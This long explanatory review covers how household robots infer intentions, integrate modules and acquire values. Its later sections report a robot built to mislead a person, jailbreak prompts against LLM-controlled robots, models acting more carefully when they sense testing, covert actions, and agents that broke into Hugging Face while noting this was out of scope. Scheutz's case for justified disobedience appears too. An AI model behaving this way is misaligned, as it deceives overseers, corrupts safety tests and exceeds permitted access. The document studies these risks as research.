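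In the tea example, the program asked an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible 8. On 25 standard planning problems, it needed no questions in 13, because it found a plan that achieved everything the person could have wanted. But one problem took an average of 29 questions, which is too many for household use.

The tests used computer-generated misunderstandings and no human participants. Mechergui and Sreedharan also assume the robot knows exactly what the person believes about it, which is the hardest part in a real home. A designer can at least collect the mistakes people commonly make about robots. If the mother says, "Put some milk in my tea," she may assume the robot would notice sour milk, as a person would. A robot that can't smell should say so before it pours, or check the date on the bottle.

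### Language models as readers of intentions

The methods above need a list of goals and a score for every action. Writing these by hand is practical for soup and salad but not for a whole household. Large language models can supply much of this information because they contain common-sense knowledge about what people usually want. If a prompt describes a woman sitting in front of half a bowl of soup with a spoon in her hand, almost any recent model will infer that she is still eating.

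In *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence*, Zheng (2026) argues that this is not enough. In most current systems, the intention is only implicit in a prompt or a reward, and it can drift during a long job. Zheng separates three things that people often confuse: a task is what to do, a goal is the outcome, and an intent also covers why the outcome is appropriate, within what limits, and when to revise it. The daughter's task is "Clear the table" and her goal is an empty table. Her intent is to have things tidy once lunch is over, which gives the robot a reason to wait. Zheng proposes that robots represent intent explicitly, so that people can inspect and correct it. This is sensible for a job that lasts an hour, but it is a conceptual framework and doesn't show that robots built this way would understand people better.

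Language-guided inverse planning combines a language model with Bayesian inference. In a version that Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lance Ying and colleagues presented in 2024, a planner calculates how likely the person's actions are under each goal, and a language model estimates how likely her words are:

P(G | actions, words) ∝ P(G) × P(actions | G) × P(words | G, actions)

Suppose the mother pulls her bowl closer, which puts the chance that she is still eating at 76%. She then says, "You can take that now," which could mean her bowl or her glass. The language model estimates that she is four times as likely to say this if she has finished, so the probability that she is still eating falls to 44%. The robot now has good reason to ask, "Your bowl or your glass?" A robot that listened only to her words might have taken the bowl.

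The researchers tested their system in a puzzle game and a simulated home. It inferred goals more accurately and gave better help than GPT-4V, a leading vision-language model of the time, and its judgements came close to those of human raters. Both settings had a small, known set of goals, so the tests didn't measure how well the method would work in a household where people's goals are open-ended.

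Tests published in 2026 focus on instructions that leave something out. In *IntentionNav* (2026), a simulated robot has to find a suitable object from a hint instead of the object's name. The hint may concern how the person feels, what is about to happen, the state of something in the room or what an object is for. Each hint appears in formal, natural, casual and emotional wordings, so the test can distinguish a robot that misunderstands the need from one that has trouble with the phrasing. Two people who labelled the type of hint in 100 cases agreed on 91, so the categories are not always clear even to people.

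*RoboIRGBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language-action models can work out which object somebody means. After a conversation that mentions two colours, the instruction may be to "pick up a cube whose color is not in that pair". Other instructions refer to "the cube there" after an earlier sentence has specified the place, or come after distracting talk. This is demanding for models that often ignored the wording altogether in the LIBERO-Plus experiments. But finding the right cube is only the literal part of understanding an instruction, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can work out why the person wants it.

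### Tests of collaboration and theory of mind

PARTNR, a benchmark that Meta published in 2024, tests how well a robot shares work with a person on 100,000 household tasks in simulated homes. People completed 93% of the tasks, while the best language models completed only 30% when they had to rely on realistic perception and skills. The models lost track of what their partner had done and recovered poorly from mistakes.

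Researchers also paired the models with real people, who controlled the human figure in the simulation. These pairs needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people together and 1.1 times as many as one person alone, so on this measure the robot was worse than no help. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what a robot could do in late 2026, but comparing a pair with a person alone is still a good test. A builder could run it in an afternoon by timing the daughter as she clears the table with the robot and without it.

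In PARTNR, however, both partners know the instruction from the start. The hard part is dividing the work rather than discovering an unspoken wish, so a robot could score well without noticing that somebody is still eating.

Theory-of-mind tests check whether a system can work out what other people believe. In the classic version, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and somebody else moves it. The system then has to say where the first person will look. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to the tasks could make its predecessor, GPT-3.5, fail. When a container was described as transparent, for example, the model still expected the person looking at it to be wrong about its contents.

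As with hazards, answering a question about someone's beliefs is easier than using the answer. SimpleToM, a test from 2024, includes a story about a shopper who picks up a sealed tube of crisps that, unknown to her, have gone mouldy. GPT-4o could tell more than 95% of the time whether the person in such a story knew about the problem. It correctly predicted what the person would do next only about half the time, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable in only about 15% of cases. Newer models may have closed much of this gap, but a robot needs these later steps most, because it has to turn a fact about the mother's beliefs into a decision about what to bring her.

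Some researchers doubt that models trained mainly on text and images can ever understand people well enough. *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* (2025), an opinion paper from the Italian Institute of Technology, calls such models passive because they absorb other people's knowledge instead of gathering experience through a body. It recommends that robots start with a few basic abilities and learn from human companions, much as Kuniyoshi proposes. The paper bases its argument on cognitive science and places both approaches decades away from practical use. Poor scores on collaboration tests are consistent with this view, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the models had little practice working with others.

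None of these tests measures quite what the tea robot needs. They mostly have one right answer, fixed in advance, and the person doesn't change her mind halfway through. Nor do they show how a robot behaves when the person is mistaken about the robot itself. (Whether a robot should always do what people intend is a separate question.)

A builder can fill some of these gaps with pairs of scenes that differ only in what the person knows. Suppose the robot has moved the mother's pills from the cupboard to a shelf, and she says, "Bring me my pills from the cupboard." If she was asleep when it moved them, she probably thinks they are still there. The robot should tell her where they are and check that she means those pills. If she watched it move them, she may mean a different packet that is still in the cupboard. A robot that responds the same way in both scenes is not using what it knows about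 her beliefs.

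## Combining the capabilities in one machine

To bring the mother the right pills, the robot has to remember where it put them, know whether she was awake at the time, understand her request and pick up the right packet. Even if developers build and test a separate module for each job, the robot could still fail because the modules don't work together.

Kuniyoshi describes this as an integration problem. Modules for recognition, decision-making, language and action pass each other symbols or numbers that a designer has defined. The same symbol can mean different things to different modules depending on the situation, which makes the robot's behaviour inconsistent. When Kuniyoshi wrote about this problem in 2019, researchers had been pointing it out for three decades.

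### The mug that looked empty

Suppose the tea robot's camera software labels a mug EMPTY when it sees no liquid inside. Three other modules use the label, and their developers each made a different assumption about it:

- The planner treats it as a sign that the mother has finished, so the mug can go to the kitchen.
- The controller treats it as permission to tilt the mug and move it quickly.
- The safety software treats it as proof that there is no hot liquid, so it switches off the rule that keeps hot drinks away from faces.

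In the laboratory, the camera looked almost straight down into the mugs, and all three assumptions were correct. In the mother's living room, the camera is a metre from the mug and 45 cm above its rim. If the mug is 8 cm wide, the camera can see only 3.6 cm down the far wall. If the mug is 10 cm deep and 60% full, the surface of the tea is 4 cm below the rim, so the camera can't see it.

The robot therefore tips the mug, which holds 300 ml of hot tea, and swings it past the mother. Each module did what its developers intended and would pass its own tests again. Better calibration wouldn't have helped, because the camera software correctly reported, with high confidence, that no liquid was visible.

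The robot gets a warning when it lifts the mug, because the mug weighs 0.3 kg more than an empty one. But the warning is useful only if the controller can correct the label, which it can't do if information flows only from the camera to the planner to the controller.

### Layers with a safety filter

The layered design has a planner that reasons in words, then a controller, then a safety filter. Meanings can diverge at every boundary between layers. Sinha and colleagues also warn of timing mismatches. If the mother stretches out her legs while the planner is working out a route past the armchair, the controller will carry out an outdated plan.

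Many engineers build the filter with a control barrier function. They define a safety margin h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

The margin h may shrink at a rate of at most γ times its current size. The designer chooses γ, which sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. Even if the margin always shrinks at the maximum rate, it is h(0) × e^(−γt) after t seconds, which approaches zero but never reaches it. If the policy proposes an action that would shrink the margin too quickly, the filter replaces it with the closest action that would not.

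Take the rule that a hot drink must stay at least half a metre from anyone's face. If d is the distance from the mug to the mother's face in metres, then h = d − 0.5. With γ at 2 per second, the mug may approach her at these speeds:

| Distance to her face | Margin h | Top speed if she sits still | Top speed if she leans forward at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
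| 0.70 m | 0.20 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.10 m | 0.2 m/s | Must back away at 0.1 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0 | 0 | Must back away at 0.3 m/s |

Suppose she is sitting still with the mug 0.7 m from her face, and the policy outputs a command to move the arm at 0.6 m/s towards her and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards her to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot can continue its task.

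The guarantee holds only if the robot measures the distance correctly and can change speed as quickly as the formula requires. At top speed, the required deceleration is γ times that speed. At a distance of 1 m this is 2 m/s², which tilts the surface of the tea by about 12 degrees. With γ at 1, the top speed at that distance halves and the tilt drops to about 3 degrees. A builder who chose γ only to protect the mother's face could therefore choose a value that makes the robot spill tea on her.

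Like other formal methods for physical safety, a barrier function can't express many of the things that matter in a home. For example, nobody has a formula for how close the robot is to confusing the mother about her pills. The condition also doesn't require the robot to do its job, since a robot that never moves the mug satisfies it as long as she keeps her distance. Two barriers can also conflict. If she leans forward while her grandson is standing right behind the robot, it may have no permitted movement, so the designer has to decide in advance which margin the robot may violate.

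The filter doesn't solve the integration problem either. In the example, it relies on the EMPTY label for information about the tea, so it never applies the rule. The mathematics is sound, but the filter can't protect her from a hazard that the robot has wrongly ruled out.

Within these limits, filters can be very useful. AEGIS, a system presented in December 2025, adds a barrier filter to a vision-language-action model. The AEGIS paper reports a 59% improvement in how often a simulated arm avoided obstacles, and a 17% increase in task success. The increase in task success makes sense, since an arm that hits an obstacle often fails its task too. It is also encouraging, because people often assume that making a robot safer makes it perform worse.

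### One network from camera to motors

The second design replaces the separate modules with a single vision-language-action model. It has no EMPTY label that someone could define badly. Training that penalises spilled tea can adjust every step from camera to motors at once. The movement can also be smoother, because the robot doesn't have to wait for a planner between picking up a mug and carrying it.

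The drawback of a single network is that people can't easily inspect it. If a layered robot tips the mug over the mother, an investigator can find the wrong label in the log within minutes. With a single network, the developers can add recordings of half-full mugs and retrain it, but they can't be sure what else the retraining has changed. Researchers have begun to work out what the numbers inside such networks represent, but Sinha and colleagues say this work is at an early stage for robots.

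A single network can make the same mistake as the modules. If every mug that looked empty in training was empty, the network could not learn from that data to distinguish looking empty from being empty. It will then tip the half-full mug too, and there will be no label that explains why.

World-action models may help with this. They learn to predict both the robot's actions and the sensor readings that follow. To predict the camera images as the robot tilts a mug, the network needs some internal representation of the tea hidden inside. It can learn this only if some training examples include spills or pouring.

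Many current systems mix the two designs. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 uses one model to write the next step in words and then produce the movement. Helix, which the American company Figure presented in February 2025, has two networks. A large one interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and passes a list of numbers to a smaller one, which controls a humanoid's upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained the two together, so nobody had to define what the numbers mean. This removes one source of mismatch, but a person can't check the numbers as they could check a plan in words.

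### One system that develops

An earlier approach to the integration problem did without internal symbols. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks of MIT began building robots from simple units that ran in parallel, each linking sensors directly to motors. The units share a body, so when one moves it, the others sense the change. In the tea example, a unit that responds to the weight of the mug would slow the arm, regardless of the camera software's output.

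Kuniyoshi thinks this works for roughly insect-level behaviour, but probably not for thought and communication, which need internal representations. He therefore proposes a third design, in which one system acquires its abilities in sequence, starting with simple movements and eventually reaching language and an understanding of other people. Each new ability would build on earlier ones in a body that already works. A robot that had learned "full" by lifting and spilling thousands of mugs would connect the word with weight and sloshing as well as appearance.

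Researchers in developmental robotics had already built robots that learn to imitate, to follow someone's attention or to discover what they can do with an object. But Kuniyoshi argues that if each ability has its own learning model, the integration problem comes back, so the same system has to learn all the abilities.

He also expects a humanlike body to make a robot easier to understand. A body limits what a person or robot can do, as the length of an arm limits where the hand can go. If people share some of the robot's limits, its behaviour can't look completely bizarre to them. This is plausible for reaching and walking, but a humanlike body wouldn't help the mother guess that the robot thinks her mug is empty.

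#### Twelve legs and a wall

Kuniyoshi's first set of experiments concerns movement without a plan. One robot had a symmetrical body and twelve legs on springs. Each leg had a sensor that measured its angle and a motor that moved it, with a simple formula in between:

f(x) = 1 − αx²

If the output becomes the next input, the formula produces chaos for values of α between about 1.4 and 2, so tiny differences grow quickly. With α = 2, starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 lead to 0.55 and −0.47 after ten steps. In the robot, the output drove the motor that moved the leg, and the sensor supplied the next input. The formulas for different legs were connected only weakly and symmetrically, if at all, and the connection specified no particular gait. The legs influenced each other mainly through the body, because pushing with one leg shifted the others.

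Within seconds, random twitching settled into regular locomotion. When the robot hit a wall, the pattern broke down and the legs moved chaotically again. About 2.5 seconds later, a new pattern emerged and carried the robot off in another direction. Nobody had programmed the gait or the turn, and the robot received no training or reward. (Kuniyoshi's account doesn't make clear whether this robot was a physical machine or a simulation.)

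The robot found a new gait without any module detecting a wall and signalling the others, so the experiment shows that a shared body can coordinate separate parts. But the robot had no task, and it had to hit the wall before it changed direction. In a home, twelve legs flailing for 2.5 seconds after a collision would be a serious hazard to anyone sitting nearby.

#### A simulated fetus

Kuniyoshi's group then applied the same idea to a human body. According to *Chaotic itinerancy within the coupled dynamics between a physical body*, early versions gave a simulated fetus 198 muscles and produced ordered movements that changed from one type to another. *An Embodied Brain Model of the Human Foetus* (Yamada, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2016) presented a much more detailed version, a fetus at 32 weeks with 390 muscles and 3,000 touch sensors in an elastic, fluid-filled womb. A model of the spinal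 cord drives the muscles. The simulated cortex, the outer part of the brain, has 2.6 million neurons and 5.3 billion synapses, laid out according to brain scans of 15 premature babies.

The cortex learned with a rule that changes the connection between two neurons according to the timing of their signals. The researchers ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds with the fetus in the womb, then repeated it with an identical fetus on a hard, flat bed. Afterwards they stimulated the head, arms, trunk and legs and recorded which parts of the cortex responded.

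The cortex that had learned in the womb formed clearer body maps than the one that had learned on the bed. For every body part tested, more of its regions responded specifically to that part. In a separate analysis of signals from muscles and joints, 21.1% of responses depended on several body parts together after learning in the womb, compared with 32.0% after learning on the bed.

The difference came from what the body felt, since the learning rule was the same in both cases. In the womb, fluid presses on a whole arm as it moves, so the touch signals from that arm tend to rise and fall together. On the bed, a leg that pushes down also changes the pressure on the back, which mixes signals from different parts of the body and makes them harder to separate.

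Yamada and colleagues then put each trained cortex into a simulated newborn's body and had it move an arm in view of its eyes. In the cortex trained in the womb, more regions responded specifically to sight and bodily sensation together. Learning about the body first therefore seemed to help the cortex combine the senses later, as the developmental approach predicts.

In these experiments, however, the cortex only received signals and didn't control the muscles. An earlier, simpler model did connect touch back to movement. It first made more jerky limb movements and then touched its face more often, in the same order as human fetuses. Kuniyoshi stresses that both changes appeared in one system without a separate mechanism for each. This is direct evidence for development in sequence, but the sequence has only two steps, both movements.

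These experiments support the claim that a body and its surroundings can organise what a simple learning system learns. The immediate benefit to robot builders is small, since they already know which sensor is on which arm. Learned body maps would be more useful if a robot's body changed, for example after a fall.

The experiments don't yet cover values, and no simulation has demonstrated Kuniyoshi's ideas about social understanding, emotion or morality. He hypothesizes that a baby might learn to distinguish itself from others because being touched by someone else produces sensations that its own movements don't predict, and that it might then learn to infer what other people see and want. He regards emotion as the basis of a value system, and thinks modelling it would require simulated internal organs and the nerves that control them. He also suggests that human morality may be partly grounded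 in the same early development, citing a study that found signs of moral sense in babies of six and ten months.

### Where values could enter the design

#### Robots that set their own learning goals

A robot that develops has to decide what to practise. Many experimental robots use curiosity, which rewards them for finding something new or getting better at something. In a home, such a robot might practise things the residents don't want, such as spending an afternoon emptying a handbag onto the floor to learn how the contents fall.

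*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) proposes directing this curiosity towards what people want. In its terms, a purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot. A desire is the robot's internal representation of a purpose, in a form that applies in any home. A goal is what satisfying the desire would look like in a particular place. Desires can be needs, which the designer builds in, or missions, which the robot learns from its user.

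Formally, let o be what the robot observes, f(o) the robot's summary of the features relevant to a desire, and Ω the set of summaries that satisfy it. The goal in a given home is then

O_G = { o : f(o) ∈ Ω }

The robot's desire is aligned with the person's purpose if the same real situations satisfy both. In the mug example, the robot's desire might be "all empty mugs are in the kitchen". The robot perceives the half-full mug as empty, so taking it away satisfies the robot's desire but frustrates the mother's purpose. The framework locates the error well because it compares real situations instead of the words that people and robots use for them. But somebody still has to discover that the situations that satisfy the robot's desire differ from those that satisfy the mother's purpose.

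An imagined scenario in the paper shows how hard it is to combine these capabilities. A robot learns that people smile when it visits them by day, but not at night when they are asleep. Its user gives it the mission of visiting people during the day, but it also visits them at night because nothing in the mission discourages it. The user then adds a penalty of 10 points for night visits and a reward of up to 1 point for recharging at night, so a night that includes both scores at most −9. The user noticed that a rule was missing only after the robot had visited people at night. That delay is tolerable when the harm is a disturbed night, but not when the danger is scalding tea. A builder should therefore include rules about serious harm as needs from the start.

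When desires conflict, the robot can choose between them at random, with higher-priority desires more likely to win. Under softmax, a standard formula for this, a safety desire with priority 5 would still lose to a cleaning desire with priority 2 about 5% of the time. If the robot chose again every half second, it could also waver like Winfield's robot at the hole. Alternatively, the robot can follow a strict hierarchy, in which it has to satisfy safety desires to a set level before it attends to anything else. This is clearly better for handling hot tea, but people have to choose the level, and if they require perfect safety, the robot will never pick up a mug.

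Baldassarre and colleagues exclude value alignment itself from the scope of their paper. Their framework includes values in the design of a learning robot, but no experiment has yet shown that using it makes a robot behave better.

#### Moral reasoning inside the architecture

Adding a few rules to a finished robot may not be enough to make it act on human values. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, follows a series of such repairs. Suppose a robot's action is wrong in some situation, so the designer forbids it. The robot now does nothing, which may also be wrong, so the designer forbids that too and tells the robot to choose the best permitted action. Then a situation arises in which every option is forbidden. If the robot falls back on the action with the highest score, it may choose badly, because the score may reflect time and energy more than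 harm.

Adding moral values to the score doesn't fully solve this. In one of Scheutz's examples, a robot can either carry a badly wounded person to hospital or call for help and wait. If carrying the person would use a lot of energy, the calculation could favour waiting, although energy should hardly count when somebody may die.

In Scheutz's hardest case, a robot looks after a largely immobile person at home. The patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot has information that the drug would be harmless, but it must consult a supervisor before giving any medicine, and the connection is down. A human carer would weigh the rule against the patient's suffering, and might break the rule and justify doing so afterwards. Scheutz concludes that robots need explicit representations of obligations, norms and values in the part of the software that chooses actions. In his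 group's earlier experiments, people accepted a robot that disobeyed orders for the good of the team, as long as it justified its disobedience.

A planner that represents both the rule and the reason for helping has an advantage over a filter at the end of the chain. The filter could only block the painkiller, but the planner could look for an alternative, such as phoning the daughter or helping the patient into a more comfortable position.

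Scheutz goes further and says robots without such reasoning will inevitably harm people. They probably will, but so will robots that have it. Designers can also settle some dilemmas in advance, for example by having a doctor authorise one dose for times when nobody can reach the supervisor. Explicit norms are also made of symbols, and a rule such as "Never give medicine without permission" works only if the planner, the camera software and the controller use the same definition of medicine. The integration problem therefore affects moral reasoning as much as anything else. Scheutz acknowledges that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of.

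#### Values through upbringing

Researchers at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa expect a robot to acquire its values through its upbringing. Their position paper *Artificial cognition vs. artificial intelligence for next-generation autonomous robotic agents* describes the general approach, in which a robot learns through its own actions and its contact with people. The paper argues that large AI models represent a chair as a three-dimensional shape, while a robot of this kind would represent it as something to sit on.

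In 2025, *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* applied this to robots built on large pretrained models. It predicts a "personality conflict" between what the model absorbed from other people's data and what the robot learns from its own experience, with no guaranteed way to resolve it. It proposes that the robot instead start from its own experience and consult large models much as people consult books. It also argues that acting is the best way to learn about causes, since a child who pushes a cup finds out what pushing does. But it cites evidence that two-year-olds can learn causes by watching others, which suggests that recordings of other people's actions can teach a robot something too.

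Morasso (2026), in *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots*, extends the argument to ethics. He calls large models "ethically agnostic", however much text they are trained on, and considers it implausible that developers can efficiently connect the models' reasoning to a robot's senses and movements. He argues that people develop ethical standards because they have bodies, grow up and live among others, so robots should develop them the same way. He suggests Always-On as a possible starting point. This system builds its own picture of its surroundings from continuous experience. He would eventually like to run it on neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of nerve cells and use little energy, but nobody has done this yet.

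The prediction of conflict is useful to robot builders. In the mug example, the camera software, trained on thousands of pictures, classifies the mug as empty, while the robot's wrist registers that it is heavy. The ethical argument is much weaker. Cruel people also have bodies and upbringings, so these can't be enough to produce good values, and Morasso presents no experiment showing that a machine needs them.

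### The reply from those who build on large models

Developers who work with large pretrained models can point out that their robots already do housework. In early 2026, Figure showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for about four minutes without human control. The robot ran a new version of Helix with a third network that keeps it balanced. The developmental approach has produced nothing comparable.

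They can also say that varied data can replace much of an upbringing. Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from different numbers of homes and tested them in new ones. The version trained on about 100 homes did almost as well as a model trained in the test homes. Such models don't have to remain passive either, and π*0.6 gained through practice some of the first-hand experience that the Genoa researchers ask for.

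On ethics, developers can point out that large models already judge many harmful instructions correctly, with or without a constitution, and that training can also change how a robot moves. The 2025 method SafeVLA penalises unsafe actions while a vision-language-action model trains in simulated homes. Its developers reported that it cut a measure of unsafe behaviour by 84% compared with the best earlier method, with no loss in task success.

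There is a practical argument too. A manufacturer can test one trained model thoroughly and copy it to every robot it sells. If each robot grew up in its own household, each would turn out differently, and someone would have to assess every one of them. (Copying has its own danger, because a fault in the model then appears in every home at once.)

These replies are convincing on competence. Several companies have already joined a large model to a robot's body, so it is hard to call the combination implausible. The replies are less convincing on values, because SafeVLA reduces only the kinds of harm that its developers thought to penalise. Integration also remains a problem. Gemini Robotics 2 still has separate models for planning and movement, and its developers have to make sure that the two are consistent about what is in the mug.

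### Putting the tea robot together

For the tea robot, a builder could reasonably use pretrained models for planning and movement, and add a barrier filter that works independently of them. From the developmental approach, the builder can borrow the idea of letting the body correct the software's mistakes:

1. The robot treats every mug as full and hot until it has checked.
2. It lifts the mug straight up by a centimetre, keeps it level and weighs it.
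3. If the weight and the camera disagree, the robot believes the weight, and every module receives the correction before the arm moves on.

A mug's total weight may not show how much tea is in it. Ceramic mugs can differ by 200 g, so a light mug holding 300 g of tea may weigh little more than a heavy mug with a few sips left. The family could have the robot weigh each of their mugs once while empty. For a visitor's mug, the robot should keep assuming there is hot tea inside.

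The builder should look for other labels like EMPTY. For each label that passes between modules, the developers of every module write down what they assume it means. They then stage situations in which one assumption holds and another fails. For the mug, they could use cold water at four levels and place the camera at three heights, which gives 12 combinations. Running each combination 20 times would mean 240 trials, which should take a day or two. The tests have to use the complete robot because each module passes when tested alone.

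## Whether understanding people makes a robot act for their good

Those trials can show that every part of the robot agrees about what is in the mug, but not that the robot will use the information for the mother's good. A con artist may understand a lonely old woman better than her children do, and use what he knows to empty her bank account. A robot could likewise have every capability on the list and know exactly what people want, yet do something else.

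### Necessary but not sufficient

The dependency argument is only that a robot in an open domain needs these capabilities, and Kuniyoshi also presents his list as requirements. This objection would be decisive against the claim that the capabilities are sufficient for value alignment, but a robot can need a capability to serve people even if the same capability could help it harm them.

The reply saves the argument, but it also means that improving the capabilities doesn't necessarily make a robot safer. As a rough sketch, suppose c is how accurately the robot predicts how its actions will affect the mother, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight it gives to her good, from −1 if it works against her to 1 if it serves her. The good it does her is then c × w. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 raises that good from 0.5 to 0.9 if w is 1, but lowers it from −0.5 to −0.9 if w is −1.

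Some philosophers expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to arrive at values by itself. One of them, Wolfhart Totschnig, argues that a fully autonomous machine would revise its goals in light of its values. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) responds that if a machine discovers its own values, people can't be sure of shaping them, so they can't guarantee that it will be friendly. They may be able to guarantee this if they impose the values and can specify them accurately.

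In existing systems, values mostly limit how a machine pursues its goals. One of Dennis's examples is an "ethical governor" that vetoes an autonomous weapon's choice of target if that choice breaks the laws of war. A later design can also make a robot consider options it had not proposed. In both cases the designers supply the values. The same is true of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the robot pursues what the person wants because the rules of the game give them the same reward.

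### Six things a robot could aim at

If designers have to supply the aim, they have to decide what it is. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible aims, which often lead to the same action but can lead to different ones.

Suppose the mother has diabetes and says, "Bring me the biscuit tin." The tin is empty, but the cupboard has a packet of biscuits that her grandson bought for a school party. She usually eats six biscuits at a time. Her glucose monitor shows a high reading, which she hasn't noticed.

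| What the robot follows | What it does | Main weakness of this target |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | Brings the empty tin | People rarely say everything they mean |
| Her intention | Brings some of the grandson's biscuits | She may intend something harmful, or be mistaken |
| The preferences her behaviour reveals | Brings six of them | Her habits may be bad for her |
| The preferences she would have if rational and informed | Brings one, which is what she would choose if she had seen the reading | Well-informed people can still want to harm themselves or others |
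| Her interests | Brings her cheese instead | What is good for her may conflict with what others are entitled to |
| Values | Leaves the packet alone, tells her about the reading and offers her something of her own | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

A robot can move from the first row to the second by inferring intentions, and to the third by observing her habits. Neither method can take it to the last row because, as Gabriel argues, studying what people do, or even what they believe, doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. People can be wrong, so a robot can't become ethical just by learning from their choices.

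Even the third row is hard to reach. Many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and emergencies are too rare for the robot to learn much from how people act in them. People also lower their expectations to suit their circumstances. If the mother stopped asking for company because nobody came, the robot could conclude that she likes to be alone.

The table oversimplifies the fifth row, because most accounts of well-being include autonomy and self-respect as well as health. A robot that overrules her about every biscuit isn't serving her interests either. The sixth row also depends on the facts, since few people would object to the robot taking the grandson's biscuits if her blood sugar were dangerously low.

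Gabriel prefers principles that combine several targets. One example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they wish unless it harms somebody else. Under a rule like this, the robot would tell the mother about the reading and then let her decide about her own food, but not about her grandson's. Gabriel thinks designers need a fair way for people who disagree to choose principles, rather than the one true moral theory. In a household, this could be a conversation between mother and daughter before the robot arrives.

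### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily a robot's understanding of people can serve a different aim. Their robot simulated its options before acting, like the one in Winfield's experiments with the hole.

Two humanoid robots, each 60 cm tall, stood in an arena with two marked spots that served as buttons. One button was right and the other wrong. One robot played a human who didn't know which was which and walked towards one of them. The other robot, the assistant, knew the answer. About once a second, it did the following:

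1. It inferred which button the "human" wanted from the direction of her movement.
2. It considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button.
3. It predicted where both of them would end up after each action, assuming that she would go wherever it pointed.
4. It scored each result and carried out the best action, as long as the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

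The score for either of them depends on d, their final distance from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Standing on the wrong button scores 0.08. If the buttons are a metre apart, standing on the right one scores almost 1. Let q_h be the score for the "human" and q_e the score for the assistant. The researchers changed only the line of code that turned these two numbers into a total:

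| Assistant | Total score | If she heads for the wrong button | If she heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Points to the right one | Doesn't interfere |
| Competitive | q_e | Goes to the right one itself | Goes to the right one itself |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Does nothing | Points to the wrong one |

The aggressive assistant gained nothing by misleading her. It used the same prediction of her movements and the same knowledge that she would trust its advice. This knowledge would let the tea robot lead her to the wrong pills as easily as to the right ones.

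The experiment repeated each condition only three times, and a machine programmed to follow advice stood in for the human. A real person would probably stop listening after losing a few times. The change was also easy because the designers had put the evaluation in a single line, and a vision-language-action model has no such line.

But someone can misdirect a learned model with words alone. In the adversary test for robot constitutions, a model without written rules disagreed with people most of the time when prompted to treat good as bad. In 2024, Alexander Robey and colleagues used automatically generated prompts to get past the safety training of language models that controlled a driving system, a wheeled robot and a robot dog. The prompts often worked on every attempt, for example in getting a robot to look for a place where a bomb would do the most harm.

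Vanderelst and Winfield consider requiring a robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it will work. They think this wouldn't stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing misuse takes laws and regulation. They also warn that developing ethical robots without them will increase the risk of malpractice. This claim is open to doubt, because companies have commercial reasons to build machines that predict people whether or not anyone works on ethics.

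A builder can still make misuse harder. The robot can refuse software that the manufacturer hasn't signed and keep a record of every change to its rules. Limits on speed and force apply whatever the robot's goal is, so they also restrain a hijacked robot. But they don't prevent bad advice. An aggressive robot can stay within these limits and still tell the mother that she hasn't taken her pills when she has.

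### Telling a test from ordinary use

Self-monitoring includes noticing that a situation is unfamiliar. The same ability could let a robot notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the robot behaves more carefully in tests than in homes, the test results will make it look safer than it is.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported an attempt to train away this kind of behaviour. They taught two of OpenAI's models written principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking rules. For one of the models, o3, the rate of covert actions across a wide range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the models more likely to mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments indicated that such reasoning made them behave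 better, so the real reduction in deception may be smaller than the measured one.

According to OpenAI's safety report, its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognizing that it is being tested) than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi quoted the report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety tests after researchers trained them on texts describing how evaluations work.

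For example, a robot might break a rule in 5% of ordinary jobs but in only 0.5% of jobs it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%, about a fifth of the rate in ordinary jobs.

A robot can behave more carefully in tests than in homes without intending to deceive anyone. If its developers corrected it only in a laboratory with tracking cameras and taped floors, it may have learned to be careful only in rooms that look like that. Laboratories are also easy to recognise because they contain things rarely found in homes, such as crash-test dummies. The evidence for this problem so far comes from software. Builders can guard against it cheaply by comparing a robot's test results with recordings from ordinary days, made with the family's permission.

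### Systems that recognise a limit and cross it

In 2026, software agents gave clear examples of the objection at the start of this section. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope". It also wrote that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and concluded that it should continue.

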